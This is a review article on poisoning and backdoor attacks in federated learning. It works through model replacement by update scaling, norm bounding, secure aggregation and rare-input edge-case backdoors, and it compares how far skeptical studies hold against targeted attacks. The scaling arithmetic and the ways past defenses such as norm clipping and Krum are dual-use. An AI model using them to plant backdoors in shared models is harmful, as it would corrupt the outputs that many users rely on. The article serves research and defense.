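# Rare-input and durable backdoors in federated learning: do they reopen the poisoning threat?

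## Federated learning, backdoors and norm bounds

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. For example, what people type on their phones is ideal for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but most people would not want to upload it because it is private.

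Federated learning gives the server's operator little say over who takes part, and attackers may control some of the devices. They can try to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave on chosen inputs. In a toy example from *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), a keyboard offers "are rude" when someone types "people from New York" but otherwise works as before. Researchers disagree about how much of a threat backdoors pose. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple limit on the size of each device's contribution blunted the backdoors it tested. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) replied that backdoors on rare inputs get past such limits. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) then concluded that production systems with lightweight defenses are highly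 robust to poisoning, and a year later *Neurotoxin* presented a backdoor that survives long after the attacker has left.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Suppose N clients are enrolled, a *client* being any device or organisation that takes part. At the start of a round the server picks n of them at random and sends each one the current global model, which is just a long list of numbers, w. Client k trains on its own data for a short while, ends up with a slightly different list wₖ, and sends back the difference, its *update*:

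Δₖ = wₖ − w

The server averages the n updates and adds the result to the global model:

w_new = w + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here η is the server learning rate. With η = 1, the new global model is the average of the n local models. Equal weights keep the arithmetic below simple, but real systems usually give more weight to clients with more data.

The server picks only some of the clients for each round because, as McMahan and colleagues found, adding more beyond a certain point helps less and less. Sun and colleagues consider it realistic for a system of mobile devices to have ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 of them in a round. If the server picks 1,000 out of ten million, any one phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking part in a given round, so an attacker with a single phone may wait a very long time. An attacker who controls a share M of all clients can expect to have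 M × n of the n clients picked for a round. With n = 30, a share of 3.3% means about one hostile client every round, and 0.33% means about one every ten rounds.

The debate over backdoors is mostly about phones, whose keyboards are the standard example of *cross-device* training. In this setting the total number of clients, N, runs from a few thousand into the billions, and only a small fraction, n, takes part in each round. Google, Apple and Meta have all built production systems of this type, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). *Cross-silo* training joins at most a hundred or so organisations, such as hospitals with medical records or banks building fraud detectors, and all of them take part in every round (n = N). Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to do much by sending false updates in cross-silo training, because contracts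 bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

### Kinds of poisoning

An *untargeted* attack aims to reduce the model's overall performance. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and leaves its other outputs nearly unchanged. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because overall performance drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that an operator who has never seen the model's best accuracy won't notice a loss of a few points. Both can be right, depending on the size of the drop. Backdoors are hard to detect for a different reason, because the operator doesn't know which inputs to test.

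Backdoors also differ in what sets them off. An *artificial* trigger is a mark the attacker adds to an input, such as a small pattern of pixels in a photograph. A *natural* or *semantic* trigger is a feature the input already contains. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

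The distinction matters because an artificial trigger works only if the attacker can alter the input when the model is used. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker with that access could leave the model alone and use an adversarial example, an input altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong. A natural trigger needs no further access. Their example is an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor in the cars' model would achieve this without the attacker having to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. The New York insult works the same way, since the victims type the trigger themselves. The *edge-case backdoors* of Wang and colleagues use natural triggers that the attacker picks for their rarity.

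How an attacker plants a backdoor depends on how much of the device they control. In *data poisoning*, they change only the client's training data, and the ordinary training software computes the update from it. In *model poisoning*, they control enough of the device to send the server any list of numbers as the update. Training follows gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the result. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. No poisoned dataset can make that gradient 50, but a client that writes its own update can send 50. Model poisoning requires getting round the security of an operating system such as Android, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect model poisoners to control far fewer clients than data poisoners do.

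### Model replacement

Averaging already makes it hard for a lone attacker to plant a backdoor. Suppose a round has 30 equally weighted clients and η = 1, and an attacker who controls one client wants to replace the global model w with a backdoored model v that they have trained. If the client sends v − w, the server divides it by 30, so the global model moves only 3.3% of the way to v, and the honest clients' updates soon outweigh that change.

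Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this by multiplying first, a technique they named *model replacement*. The compromised client sends

Δ₁ = 30 · (v − w)

and the server, following its usual rule, computes

w_new = w + [30 · (v − w) + Δ₂ + … + Δ₃₀] / 30 = v + (Δ₂ + … + Δ₃₀) / 30

The division undoes the multiplication, leaving v plus the honest clients' contribution. That contribution is small once the model has nearly converged, because the honest clients' updates then point in different directions and largely cancel. The new global model is therefore approximately v. For other settings, the factor is n/η instead of 30.

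Wang and colleagues say the attack requires a model close to convergence and an attacker who knows a few facts about the system, such as the number of users. Neither condition protects a defender much. Production models continue training after they converge, and an attacker who doesn't know the right scaling factor can raise it round by round while watching the effect. A factor that is somewhat too small still works fairly well.

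Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on next-word prediction with text from 83,293 Reddit users. In both systems the server gave each update a weight of about one hundredth, so the attacker scaled its update by 100. One compromised client in one round (a *single-shot* attack, as opposed to a *continuous* one over many rounds) raised *backdoor accuracy*, the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, to almost 100%. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. The backdoor then weakened gradually as honest training continued. Data poisoning alone, with one client in one round, failed to plant the backdoor.

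### Norm bounding

Scaling leaves an obvious mark: an update multiplied by 30 is 30 times as long. Length here means the ordinary Euclidean norm ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the update. *Norm bounding*, also known as norm clipping, puts a ceiling B on it:

clip(Δ) = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / B)

The server scales any update longer than B down to length B, keeping its direction, and leaves other updates unchanged. It could discard the longer updates instead, but Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows B and keeps updates just within it, and both policies have the same effect on that attacker.

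Since the server then divides each clipped update by n, one client can move the global model by at most B/n when η = 1. Sun and colleagues tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, so the most one client could move the model was 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 respectively. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so a bound of 3 clipped very few of them.

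Clipping limits model replacement. Suppose the backdoored model v lies at a distance of 2 from w, about the length of one of the longer honest updates, and the attacker's scaled update has length 60. The server shrinks that update to length 3 and averages it with the others, which moves the global model 0.1 closer to v, a twentieth of the way. Without the bound, the global model would have reached v in one step.

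*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested a norm bound on a digit task with 30 clients per round. Without the bound, one client planted a backdoor on common inputs by scaling its update thirtyfold in a single round. A bound of 4 prevented the backdoor, including when the attacker tried three strategies designed with the bound in mind.

The bound limits how far each client can move the model per round, but not in which direction. An attacker with two clients in the same round can move the model twice as far, and one who returns for 20 rounds can move it 20 × 0.1 = 2 if honest clients' updates don't counteract the movement. A subtler attack is to look for a backdoored model within 0.1 of the current one. Sun and colleagues built this attack themselves. The client trains on the backdoor while repeatedly pulling its model back to within B/n of w, then scales up the update so that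 it just fits under B. Success depends on whether a working backdoor exists that close to w and on how strongly honest clients' updates counteract it. They counteract it most when honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, so much of the later argument concerns inputs that hardly any other clients have.

Operators also have a privacy reason to clip. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals little about any one user. Training with it usually involves bounding each client's contribution and then adding random noise. Daly and colleagues report that by 2024 Google had trained and launched more than thirty language models with such a guarantee for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The skeptics can therefore fairly assume a norm bound, at least for a keyboard like Gboard, but a bound chosen for privacy may not be the one that best stops an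 attacker.

### Secure aggregation

A norm bound is a crude check because it measures only an update's length. A server that could see every update could compare them and drop the outliers, but updates can reveal private data. A keyboard model typically has some parameters that belong to a single word, and training changes them only if the user typed that word, so the nonzero entries of an update can reveal which words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) gave this example in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, where they proposed *secure aggregation*, a protocol that shows the server the sum of the updates but hides each client's own.

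In secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 5, 8 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on 13, and clients 2 and 3 on 71. Client 1 sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58. Client 2 sends 8 − 40 + 71 = 39. Client 3 sends 2 − 13 − 71, which wraps round to 18. None of these numbers reveals anything by itself, but they add up to 115, which wraps round to 15, the sum of the original values. In practice, clients mask every entry of a very long update this way. Some phones also drop out partway through a round, leaving masks that nothing cancels, so in the full protocol clients hold pieces of one another's secrets, from which the server can rebuild the missing masks.

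A server that receives only the sum of the clients' updates can neither spot a malicious update nor trace it to a sender, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stressed. Defenses that compare clients with one another would have to run inside general-purpose cryptography, which Lycklama and colleagues judge to require far too much computation. A norm bound is more practical because it applies to each update separately. Each client can shrink its own update before masking it, and nobody else needs to inspect it.

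However, a compromised client can skip shrinking its update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that their protocol does not check whether inputs are within any bounds, so a hostile client could, for instance, double its values. With the techniques they knew, a single proof of good behaviour would have required more resources than the entire protocol. A norm bound does not defend against model poisoning if only honest clients obey it. In the system of Lycklama and colleagues, each client therefore attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the update is short enough without learning anything else about it. Under secure aggregation, norm bounds need a check of this kind, or hardware that the attacker cannot tamper with, to work as a defense.

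Google has since taken the hardware approach for its keyboard, though for privacy and efficiency. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. A program open to public inspection then trains the model inside *trusted execution environments*, server hardware that keeps the data hidden from the operator and can prove what code it is running. A hijacked phone therefore has no update to scale up, and the training program can apply a norm bound without asking any client for a proof. Model replacement seems to be ruled out for models trained this way, but a hijacked phone can still send poisoned data, and whether that can plant a backdoor within the bound remains an open question.

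## What the skeptical assessments tested

The case that poisoning does little harm in production rests mainly on two papers, which share an author, Peter Kairouz of Google, but cover different attacks. Sun and colleagues tested backdoors only on handwritten digits and with at least 0.33% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues used three datasets and far fewer attackers, but tested only untargeted poisoning. Neither group tested a backdoor with as few compromised clients as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

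### Sevens read as ones

Sun and colleagues used the digits from EMNIST, a handwriting dataset already divided by writer. This gave them 3,383 clients with about 100 images each, and the clients differed from one another roughly as real users do. The server picked 30 of them per round to train a small image classifier.

The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only when the 7s came from certain writers. Most experiments used 30 target writers, with about 300 images in total. Unlike in earlier research, honest clients could hold correctly labelled images of the same kind. This makes the attack harder because honest clients keep training the model to classify those images correctly. The assumption is reasonable for 7s, which everybody writes, but less reasonable for inputs that few clients have.

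In other respects, Sun and colleagues' assumptions favored the attacker, who had a clean sample of the training data, knew the norm bound and could coordinate several compromised clients in the same round. In most of the tests, a compromised client also took part at regular intervals. The attack was slightly less effective when the server picked clients at random.

Sun and colleagues compared compromising 3.3% of clients, which put one attacker in every round, with compromising 0.33%, which put one in every tenth round. Even with no defense, the backdoor's success depended heavily on this share and declined as the share fell below 1%, which would be 100,000 phones in a system of ten million. They concluded that an attacker needs a large number of compromised clients for reasonable success.

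With a norm bound of 10, the backdoor became harder to plant as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 20, 30 and 50. The paper gives two reasons: a model of fixed size has to fit more exceptions without getting worse at its main task, and honest clients hold more examples that correct the damage. A backdoor with fewer target writers is therefore easier to plant, so the results for 30 writers don't show the most that an attacker with fewer targets could achieve.

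Sun and colleagues then varied the norm bound, with one attacker in every round. A bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop it, although most honest updates had norms below 2. Adding a little random noise to the model after clipping at 5 helped, again with little loss of main-task accuracy. The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but a plot label gives it as the standard deviation, which would mean considerably less noise. The amount is small by the standards of differential privacy because the aim was only to disrupt the attack.

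The difference between 3 and 5 is a problem for a defender because Sun and colleagues don't explain how to choose the bound or the noise, and an operator who doesn't know what the backdoor is can't check whether a given setting has stopped it. The operator could choose a very low bound, but a low enough bound will slow down honest training.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reaches more modest conclusions than its title might suggest. It says that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks" and lists stronger attacks that it did not test. An attacker might directly compute the most damaging update that fits under the bound, instead of training a backdoored model and pulling it back towards the current one. An attacker who expects to take part in several rounds might also plan across them. The paper leaves open how model size affects the attack, though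 a larger model may have more spare capacity to hide a backdoor. The researchers released their code so that others could try new attacks.

### Untargeted poisoning at production scale

Early in their paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues say they will use "poisoning" to mean only untargeted poisoning. They chose it partly because it affects every user and every kind of input. For example, a company might gain an edge by lowering the accuracy of a competitor's model from 85% to around 80%, which the competitor might not notice for a long time. They also found that nobody had studied untargeted attacks under production conditions, and they consider these attacks harder to carry out than backdoors.

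These are good reasons to study untargeted attacks, but not to expect backdoors to fail under the same conditions. If it is harder to spoil a model's answers on every input than on a few chosen ones, backdoors may even succeed where untargeted attacks fail.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' most influential contribution is probably a set of limits on the share of clients an attacker could plausibly control. Earlier papers on untargeted attacks had typically compromised 20% to 50% of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that someone who only poisons data could reach about 0.1% of clients, and someone who sends false updates about 0.01%, largely because a big network of hijacked phones is expensive to run. For Gboard, these limits still allow a million and 100,000 phones. They are informed judgements rather than measurements,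 based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts.

The experiments covered both data poisoning and model poisoning, and Shejwalkar and colleagues designed new attacks for both. The data poisoner acts only once, before training starts, and never sees the model. In the new attack, it mislabels very large numbers of images. The model poisoner sees the current model whenever the server picks a compromised device, and adapts the false updates as training goes on. Its new attack runs training backwards to increase the model's errors, then scales the result to get past whatever defense the server uses.

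They tried these attacks on FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes), on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. With plain averaging and no defense, they report the following accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% compromised | Model poisoning, 0.01% compromised |
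|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures are from the paper's introduction. A later passage gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, and the difference is not explained. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. If the introduction is right, that seems too strong for model poisoning, which caused losses of 9 or 10 points on two datasets. They themselves call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system.

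They attribute the robustness to how the server samples clients. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server would select a compromised client about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST experiment. (For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the figure presumably stands for how often an attacker appears.) But Daly and colleagues, who include Kairouz, report that production servers have limited control over which clients take part, because a phone trains only when it meets conditions such as being idle and on an unmetered connection. An attacker who keeps hijacked phones in that state might get them selected more often than their share of clients suggests.

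The results for norm bounding are much stronger. Within the practical limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets, and in most settings this was still true with 1% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a 5,000-round test with model poisoners at 0.1% of clients, ten times their own limit. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding. It did not fall with two more elaborate defenses, Multi-Krum (which keeps only updates that lie close to one another) and trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values for each number in the model). But Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, and a production round can have 5,000 updates. Norm bounding only measures each update once. Since it protected about as well in nearly all the other tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that operators have little need for defenses that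 require more computation.

Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning. In the main FEMNIST experiments, each compromised client trained on 20,000 mislabelled images, while an honest client had about 20. When Shejwalkar and colleagues capped the poisoned data at 100 times the average, the damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 became negligible, even with 1% of clients compromised. A backdoor may need far less data than the cap allows. On FEMNIST, the cap would allow about 2,000 images per client, and the whole backdoor used by Sun and colleagues consisted of about 300 images.

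For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations, each collecting data from many users, and had a small percentage of the users submit poisoned data. They tried spreading these users evenly and concentrating them in a few organisations. Neither arrangement had any real effect on accuracy, even with plain averaging, because there was far more honest data than poisoned data. They did not test model poisoning here because they consider it unrealistic against such organisations, and it should be just as unrealistic when the goal is a backdoor. The argument about honest data is less convincing for a backdoor on inputs that the other organisations never see.

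### Do the results extend to backdoors?

In their introduction, Shejwalkar and colleagues state that even simple, low-cost defenses can effectively protect production systems against poisoning. Their appendix indicates that this claim doesn't cover backdoors, which a reader who has forgotten their definition of poisoning could easily miss. They explain there why known backdoor attacks can't simply be turned into untargeted ones, and they remark that basic label flipping "can insert a backdoor in FL with state-of-the-art defenses", citing Wang and colleagues. They add that the same kind of label flipping has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system. So they accepted that an attack could insert a backdoor even if it failed as an untargeted attack.

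Zhang and colleagues raise this objection in *Neurotoxin*. They write that work that considers poisoning ineffective "mainly" concerns untargeted attacks, whereas theirs are backdoors. They are right about the scope but not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite Shejwalkar and colleagues as evidence that norm clipping is enough to mitigate attacks, and hence that their own backdoor has beaten a strong defense. But if results for untargeted attacks don't carry over to backdoors, those results can't show that norm clipping is a strong defense against backdoors.

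Several of the skeptics had already drawn a similar distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey led by Kairouz and McMahan, notes that a targeted attack may need fewer attackers than an untargeted one because its goal is narrower, and that a single round may be enough. It adds that defenses against untargeted attacks "often fail to address targeted attacks". Because a backdoor leaves overall accuracy unchanged, a defense can preserve accuracy without removing the backdoor.

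Shejwalkar and colleagues score attacks in a way that makes this problem worse. They compare the best accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, with and without the attack. This is reasonable for untargeted poisoning, because an operator who sees accuracy collapse can go back to an earlier version of the model. But an operator can't use accuracy to find a version without a backdoor, since versions with and without one may be equally accurate. A model could therefore show no loss of accuracy on this measure and still contain a working backdoor.

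Their finding that plain averaging is robust doesn't extend to backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one compromised client in one round to bring backdoor accuracy to almost 100%. If such a client is selected once in 200 rounds, an untargeted attack may achieve little, but that one round is enough to plant a backdoor by model replacement. The backdoor will then fade, so the attacker still needs lucky timing or a way to make it last.

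Norm bounding stops crude model replacement whatever the attacker's goal. It is less clear whether it also stops a backdoor small enough to fit under the bound. The only evidence in these two papers comes from the digit experiments of Sun and colleagues, which Shejwalkar and colleagues also rely on when they mention norm bounding as a defense against targeted attacks. The later RoFL experiments point the same way, but they also used digits for the backdoor on common inputs.

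The skeptics' limits on the number of attackers carry over best to backdoors, because breaking into a phone is equally hard whether the attacker then wants to ruin the model or plant a backdoor in it. The skeptics can fairly object that backdoor research assumes too many attackers. The smallest share that Sun and colleagues tested, 0.33%, is 33 times the proposed limit for model poisoning. Zhang and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues in support of attackers with "less than 1%" of devices, although the limits in that work are 10 to 100 times lower. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defenses under common conditions, gives the attacker 10% of all clients.

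### Later tests

Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr again left out backdoors in *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan et al., 2025), written with other colleagues. The paper calls backdoors "much weaker" than untargeted attacks because they affect only a subset of inputs. That measures an attack's strength by how many inputs it affects. But backdoors are narrow on purpose, and an operator can't tell from the number of affected inputs how easy a backdoor is to plant or how much harm it could do on those inputs.

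Khan and colleagues also tested a larger system, a next-word predictor trained on posts from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round and plain averaging of their updates. An untargeted attack did serious damage with 20% of clients compromised, but none below 2%. The lack of damage is surprising, because at just under 2% an average round includes almost one compromised client, and Shejwalkar and colleagues had found that a single such client could stop an undefended model from learning. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset. The server's use of Adam to apply the averaged update may also have contributed, because this optimiser rescales each number according to the size of recent updates and so blunts very large ones. The test measured accuracy, so it does not show whether so few clients could have planted a backdoor.

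Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, come closer to testing what the earlier skeptics left out. They agree that researchers have exaggerated the danger by assuming too many attackers, attackers who appear on schedule and clients who are all alike, but they applied this critique to backdoors. They reran six attacks, including model replacement, edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin. Their server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and between 1% and 10% of the clients were hostile. Clients differed in their data, computing power and connections, and attackers could not scale up their updates. Chen and colleagues averaged backdoor accuracy over the last tenth of training so that a lucky final round would not mislead them.

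Several of the attacks had looked almost uniformly successful under the usual laboratory conditions, but results under the more realistic ones varied a great deal with the attack and the dataset. Several attacks still reached high backdoor accuracy on photographs and text, but others did poorly on tables of records, and adding attackers did not always help. One attack on a shopping dataset worked well at a particular share of attackers but also severely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would probably notice. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors "remain a real threat", though a less reliable one than the literature implies.

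This is good evidence against assuming that backdoors fail because untargeted attacks do, but it doesn't refute the skeptics within the limits they propose. One hostile client in 100 is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning and a hundred times their limit for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues also used no norm bound or other defense. They justify this with a survey of 14 software platforms for federated learning, 11 of which list no protection against poisoning. But most of the 14 support differential privacy, and an operator who turns it on will normally also be clipping updates.

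On Texas100, one of the datasets of records, model replacement and Neurotoxin had low backdoor accuracy no matter how many clients were hostile. The edge-case attack, by contrast, was consistently effective and reduced the model's ordinary accuracy comparatively little.

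## Backdoors on rare inputs

The edge-case attack that did so well on Texas100 comes from Wang and colleagues. They chose inputs that honest clients hardly ever have, whereas Sun and colleagues had targeted 7s, which everybody writes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such backdoors got past norm clipping and several more elaborate defenses. Their argument assumes that the inputs would be as rare among millions of phones as they were in the simulations, which is hard to establish.

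### The definition

Wang and colleagues define rarity by probability. Suppose inputs x follow a distribution P_X, and the attacker has a set D_edge of examples (x, y), each consisting of an input and a label. The set is a *p-edge-case set* if

P_X(x) ≤ p for every (x, y) in D_edge, where p is small and p > 0

The definition doesn't restrict the labels, so the attacker can choose any wrong answer as y. The attacker wants a model that outputs y on these inputs and stays accurate on everything else.

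They exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur are easier to detect than inputs that occur occasionally. For example, a filter on a photograph classifier could reasonably flag a handwritten digit as foreign, but it shouldn't flag a plane with unusual paintwork. However, the formula still allows inputs that never occur, because an input with probability zero satisfies P_X(x) ≤ p for any positive p. A set of handwritten digits would therefore qualify. The condition 0 < P_X(x) ≤ p would match their explanation.

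An edge-case input is a natural trigger, with no added mark, that the model could plausibly meet and would normally get right. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked how this differs from the semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, such as the one on green cars. The main difference is that a semantic trigger can be common. For example, many honest users type the natural phrase "people from New York". Wang and colleagues chose triggers for their rarity, though they acknowledge that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already noticed that backdoors work best when only the attacker holds the targeted examples.

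The value of p is hard to interpret by itself, because any particular photograph is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. An input therefore has to be compared with typical ones. To estimate how typical a digit image was, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary examples through a trained classifier, recorded the outputs of one of its last layers and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to them, one per class. By this measure, digits from old Swedish church records were far less typical than those in MNIST, a standard digit dataset.

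The same NeurIPS reviewer called the construction of edge-case sets "loosely defined" and objected that almost any images from outside MNIST, even photographs, might get similar scores. The objection seems right, because a low score shows that the Swedish digits are unlike MNIST digits but not whether they lie in the tail of the distribution or outside it. The exclusion of p = 0 depends on that distinction.

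### Why rarity helps

Honest clients correct a planted answer only if training on their own data pushes against it. Suppose the attacker has taught the model to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. If a client has a correctly labelled photo of such a plane, the model makes a large error on it, and the client's update pushes the model back towards "airplane". A client with only photos of cats and ships has no such error to correct. Its training may still disturb the backdoor, because all inputs share the same parameters, but it doesn't consistently push the model towards the right answer.

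Clients with photos of other planes fall in between. Training on those photos also reinforces the right answer for Southwest planes, to the extent that the model represents the two alike. An attacker therefore does best with inputs that are both rare and unlike ordinary inputs. This is consistent with a theorem by Wang and colleagues, under which a backdoor requires a bigger change to the model when its targets lie close to ordinary inputs.

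### Three attackers and five tasks

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker. A *data-only* attacker gives the compromised client a mixture of correctly labeled ordinary examples and mislabeled rare ones. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of data poisoning didn't work in federated learning.

A *norm-limited* attacker also controls the training procedure and keeps the client's model close enough to the global model that a norm bound won't shrink the update. The attacker can add *scaling* to cancel the averaging while staying under the bound.

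Suppose the bound is 2 and ten equally weighted clients take part. Without scaling, the attacker can look for a backdoored model up to 2 away from the global model, but the server moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards it. With scaling, the attacker must find a working backdoor within 0.2, but the global model then ends up close to it in one step. Sun and colleagues had already built the version with scaling, so the edge-case attack is new mainly in which inputs it targets.

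The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from Swedish church records | "1" |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | A class picked at random |
| Sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
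| Next word (Reddit) | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word, such as "rude" |

The paper's appendix gives 10 clients per round for Reddit instead of 100. Training didn't start from scratch in any of the tasks. The CIFAR-10 model started at 77.68% accuracy and the digit model at 88%, so the attacks targeted models that had already learned most of their main task.

The sets of rare inputs were small. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 Southwest photos from Google Images and collected 320 tweets about Lanthimos. They gave the attacker 66 of 660 Swedish 7s, mixed with 100 ordinary digits. The attacker's Reddit data contained the Athens sentence 100 times, each time after a different piece of ordinary text.

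### Results against defenses

Wang and colleagues tried the attacks on CIFAR-10, digits and tweets against norm clipping and three defenses that compare clients' updates. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, while Multi-Krum keeps several. RFA replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, so a few outliers can't move the result far. One attacker took part in every tenth round.

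They report that both kinds of model poisoner, with and without scaling, could get past all these defenses after some tuning. Krum even strengthened the attack in some cases. When it picks the malicious update, it throws away all the honest ones, so the attacker replaces the global model without any scaling. (They therefore didn't test the scaled attack against Krum.)

The data-only attack had mixed results:

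| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Worked | Worked |
| RFA | Worked | Worked |
| Multi-Krum | Failed | Worked |
| Krum | Failed | Failed |

Training on mislabelled images of planes moved the client's model unusually far, so Krum and Multi-Krum rejected the update. With tweets, the update was close enough to the others for Multi-Krum to accept it, but Krum, which is stricter, rejected it. Norm clipping and RFA slowed the data-only attack, but the attacker could still plant the backdoor gradually by taking part again in later rounds.

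The result against norm clipping matters most for the skeptics, since Krum and Multi-Krum need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. That data poisoning was enough also matters because Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could poison the data of ten times as many clients as the attacker could fully control.

Wang and colleagues' digit task can be compared fairly directly with Sun and colleagues', because both groups had the same numbers of clients and wanted 7s read as 1s. Sun and colleagues largely stopped their backdoor with a bound of 3, although an attacker took part in every round. Wang and colleagues set a tighter bound of 2 and had an attacker in only one round out of ten, yet they report that the model poisoners still succeeded. The switch from ordinary 7s to Swedish ones may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different models and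 training settings, and Wang and colleagues don't report testing a backdoor on ordinary 7s under the same bound, which would have isolated the effect of rarity.

The evidence on noise is less consistent. The introduction to *Attack of the Tails* lists defenses based on differential privacy among those the attacks withstand. But in a later experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to the averaged model could defend against the backdoor, though it somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. The NeurIPS reviewer was surprised that noise seemed so ineffective in the main results and wondered whether the defense was properly calibrated. It seems that a little noise failed, while more noise worked but made the model worse.

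### When honest clients have the rare examples too

By default, only the attacker held any of the rare examples. Wang and colleagues varied this by giving honest clients 0%, 50% or 90% of the rare examples, correctly labelled, and giving the attacker the rest. The data-only attack became less effective on all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, they still describe the attack as "relatively strong" when that share is 50%.

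The NeurIPS reviewer had expected the attack to do much worse with equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels, and suggested that the way the examples were spread among clients might explain why it didn't. This explanation is probably right. Only about 2% of honest clients held correctly labeled examples in the 50% case, and about 5% in the 90% case. On CIFAR-10, 2% is 4 clients out of 200. With 10 clients picked per round, any of those 4 would take part about once every five rounds, while the attacker took part once every ten.

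The attacker also had more examples per client. Rotated copies of the Southwest photos brought the training set to 784 images. Assuming an even split among the honest holders, the attacker would have 392 images in the 50% case and each of the 4 honest clients would have 98. Over 100 rounds, that comes to:

- Attacker: 10 appearances × 392 = 3,920 images labelled "truck"
- Honest clients: 4 clients × 5 appearances × 98 = 1,960 images labelled "airplane"

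So even with an equal split of the examples, the wrong label appears twice as often as the correct one in training. In the 90% case, the same calculation gives about 780 wrong labels and 3,500 correct ones. This ignores how strongly each update affects the model, but it makes the attack's good result at 50% much less surprising.

In a further Reddit experiment, Wang and colleagues spread the correct examples much more widely, distributing 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a positive sentence about Athens at random among the 80,000 clients. With 10 clients per round, honest clients would contribute about 50 or 90 copies in ten rounds, still fewer than the attacker's 100 copies of the negative sentence.

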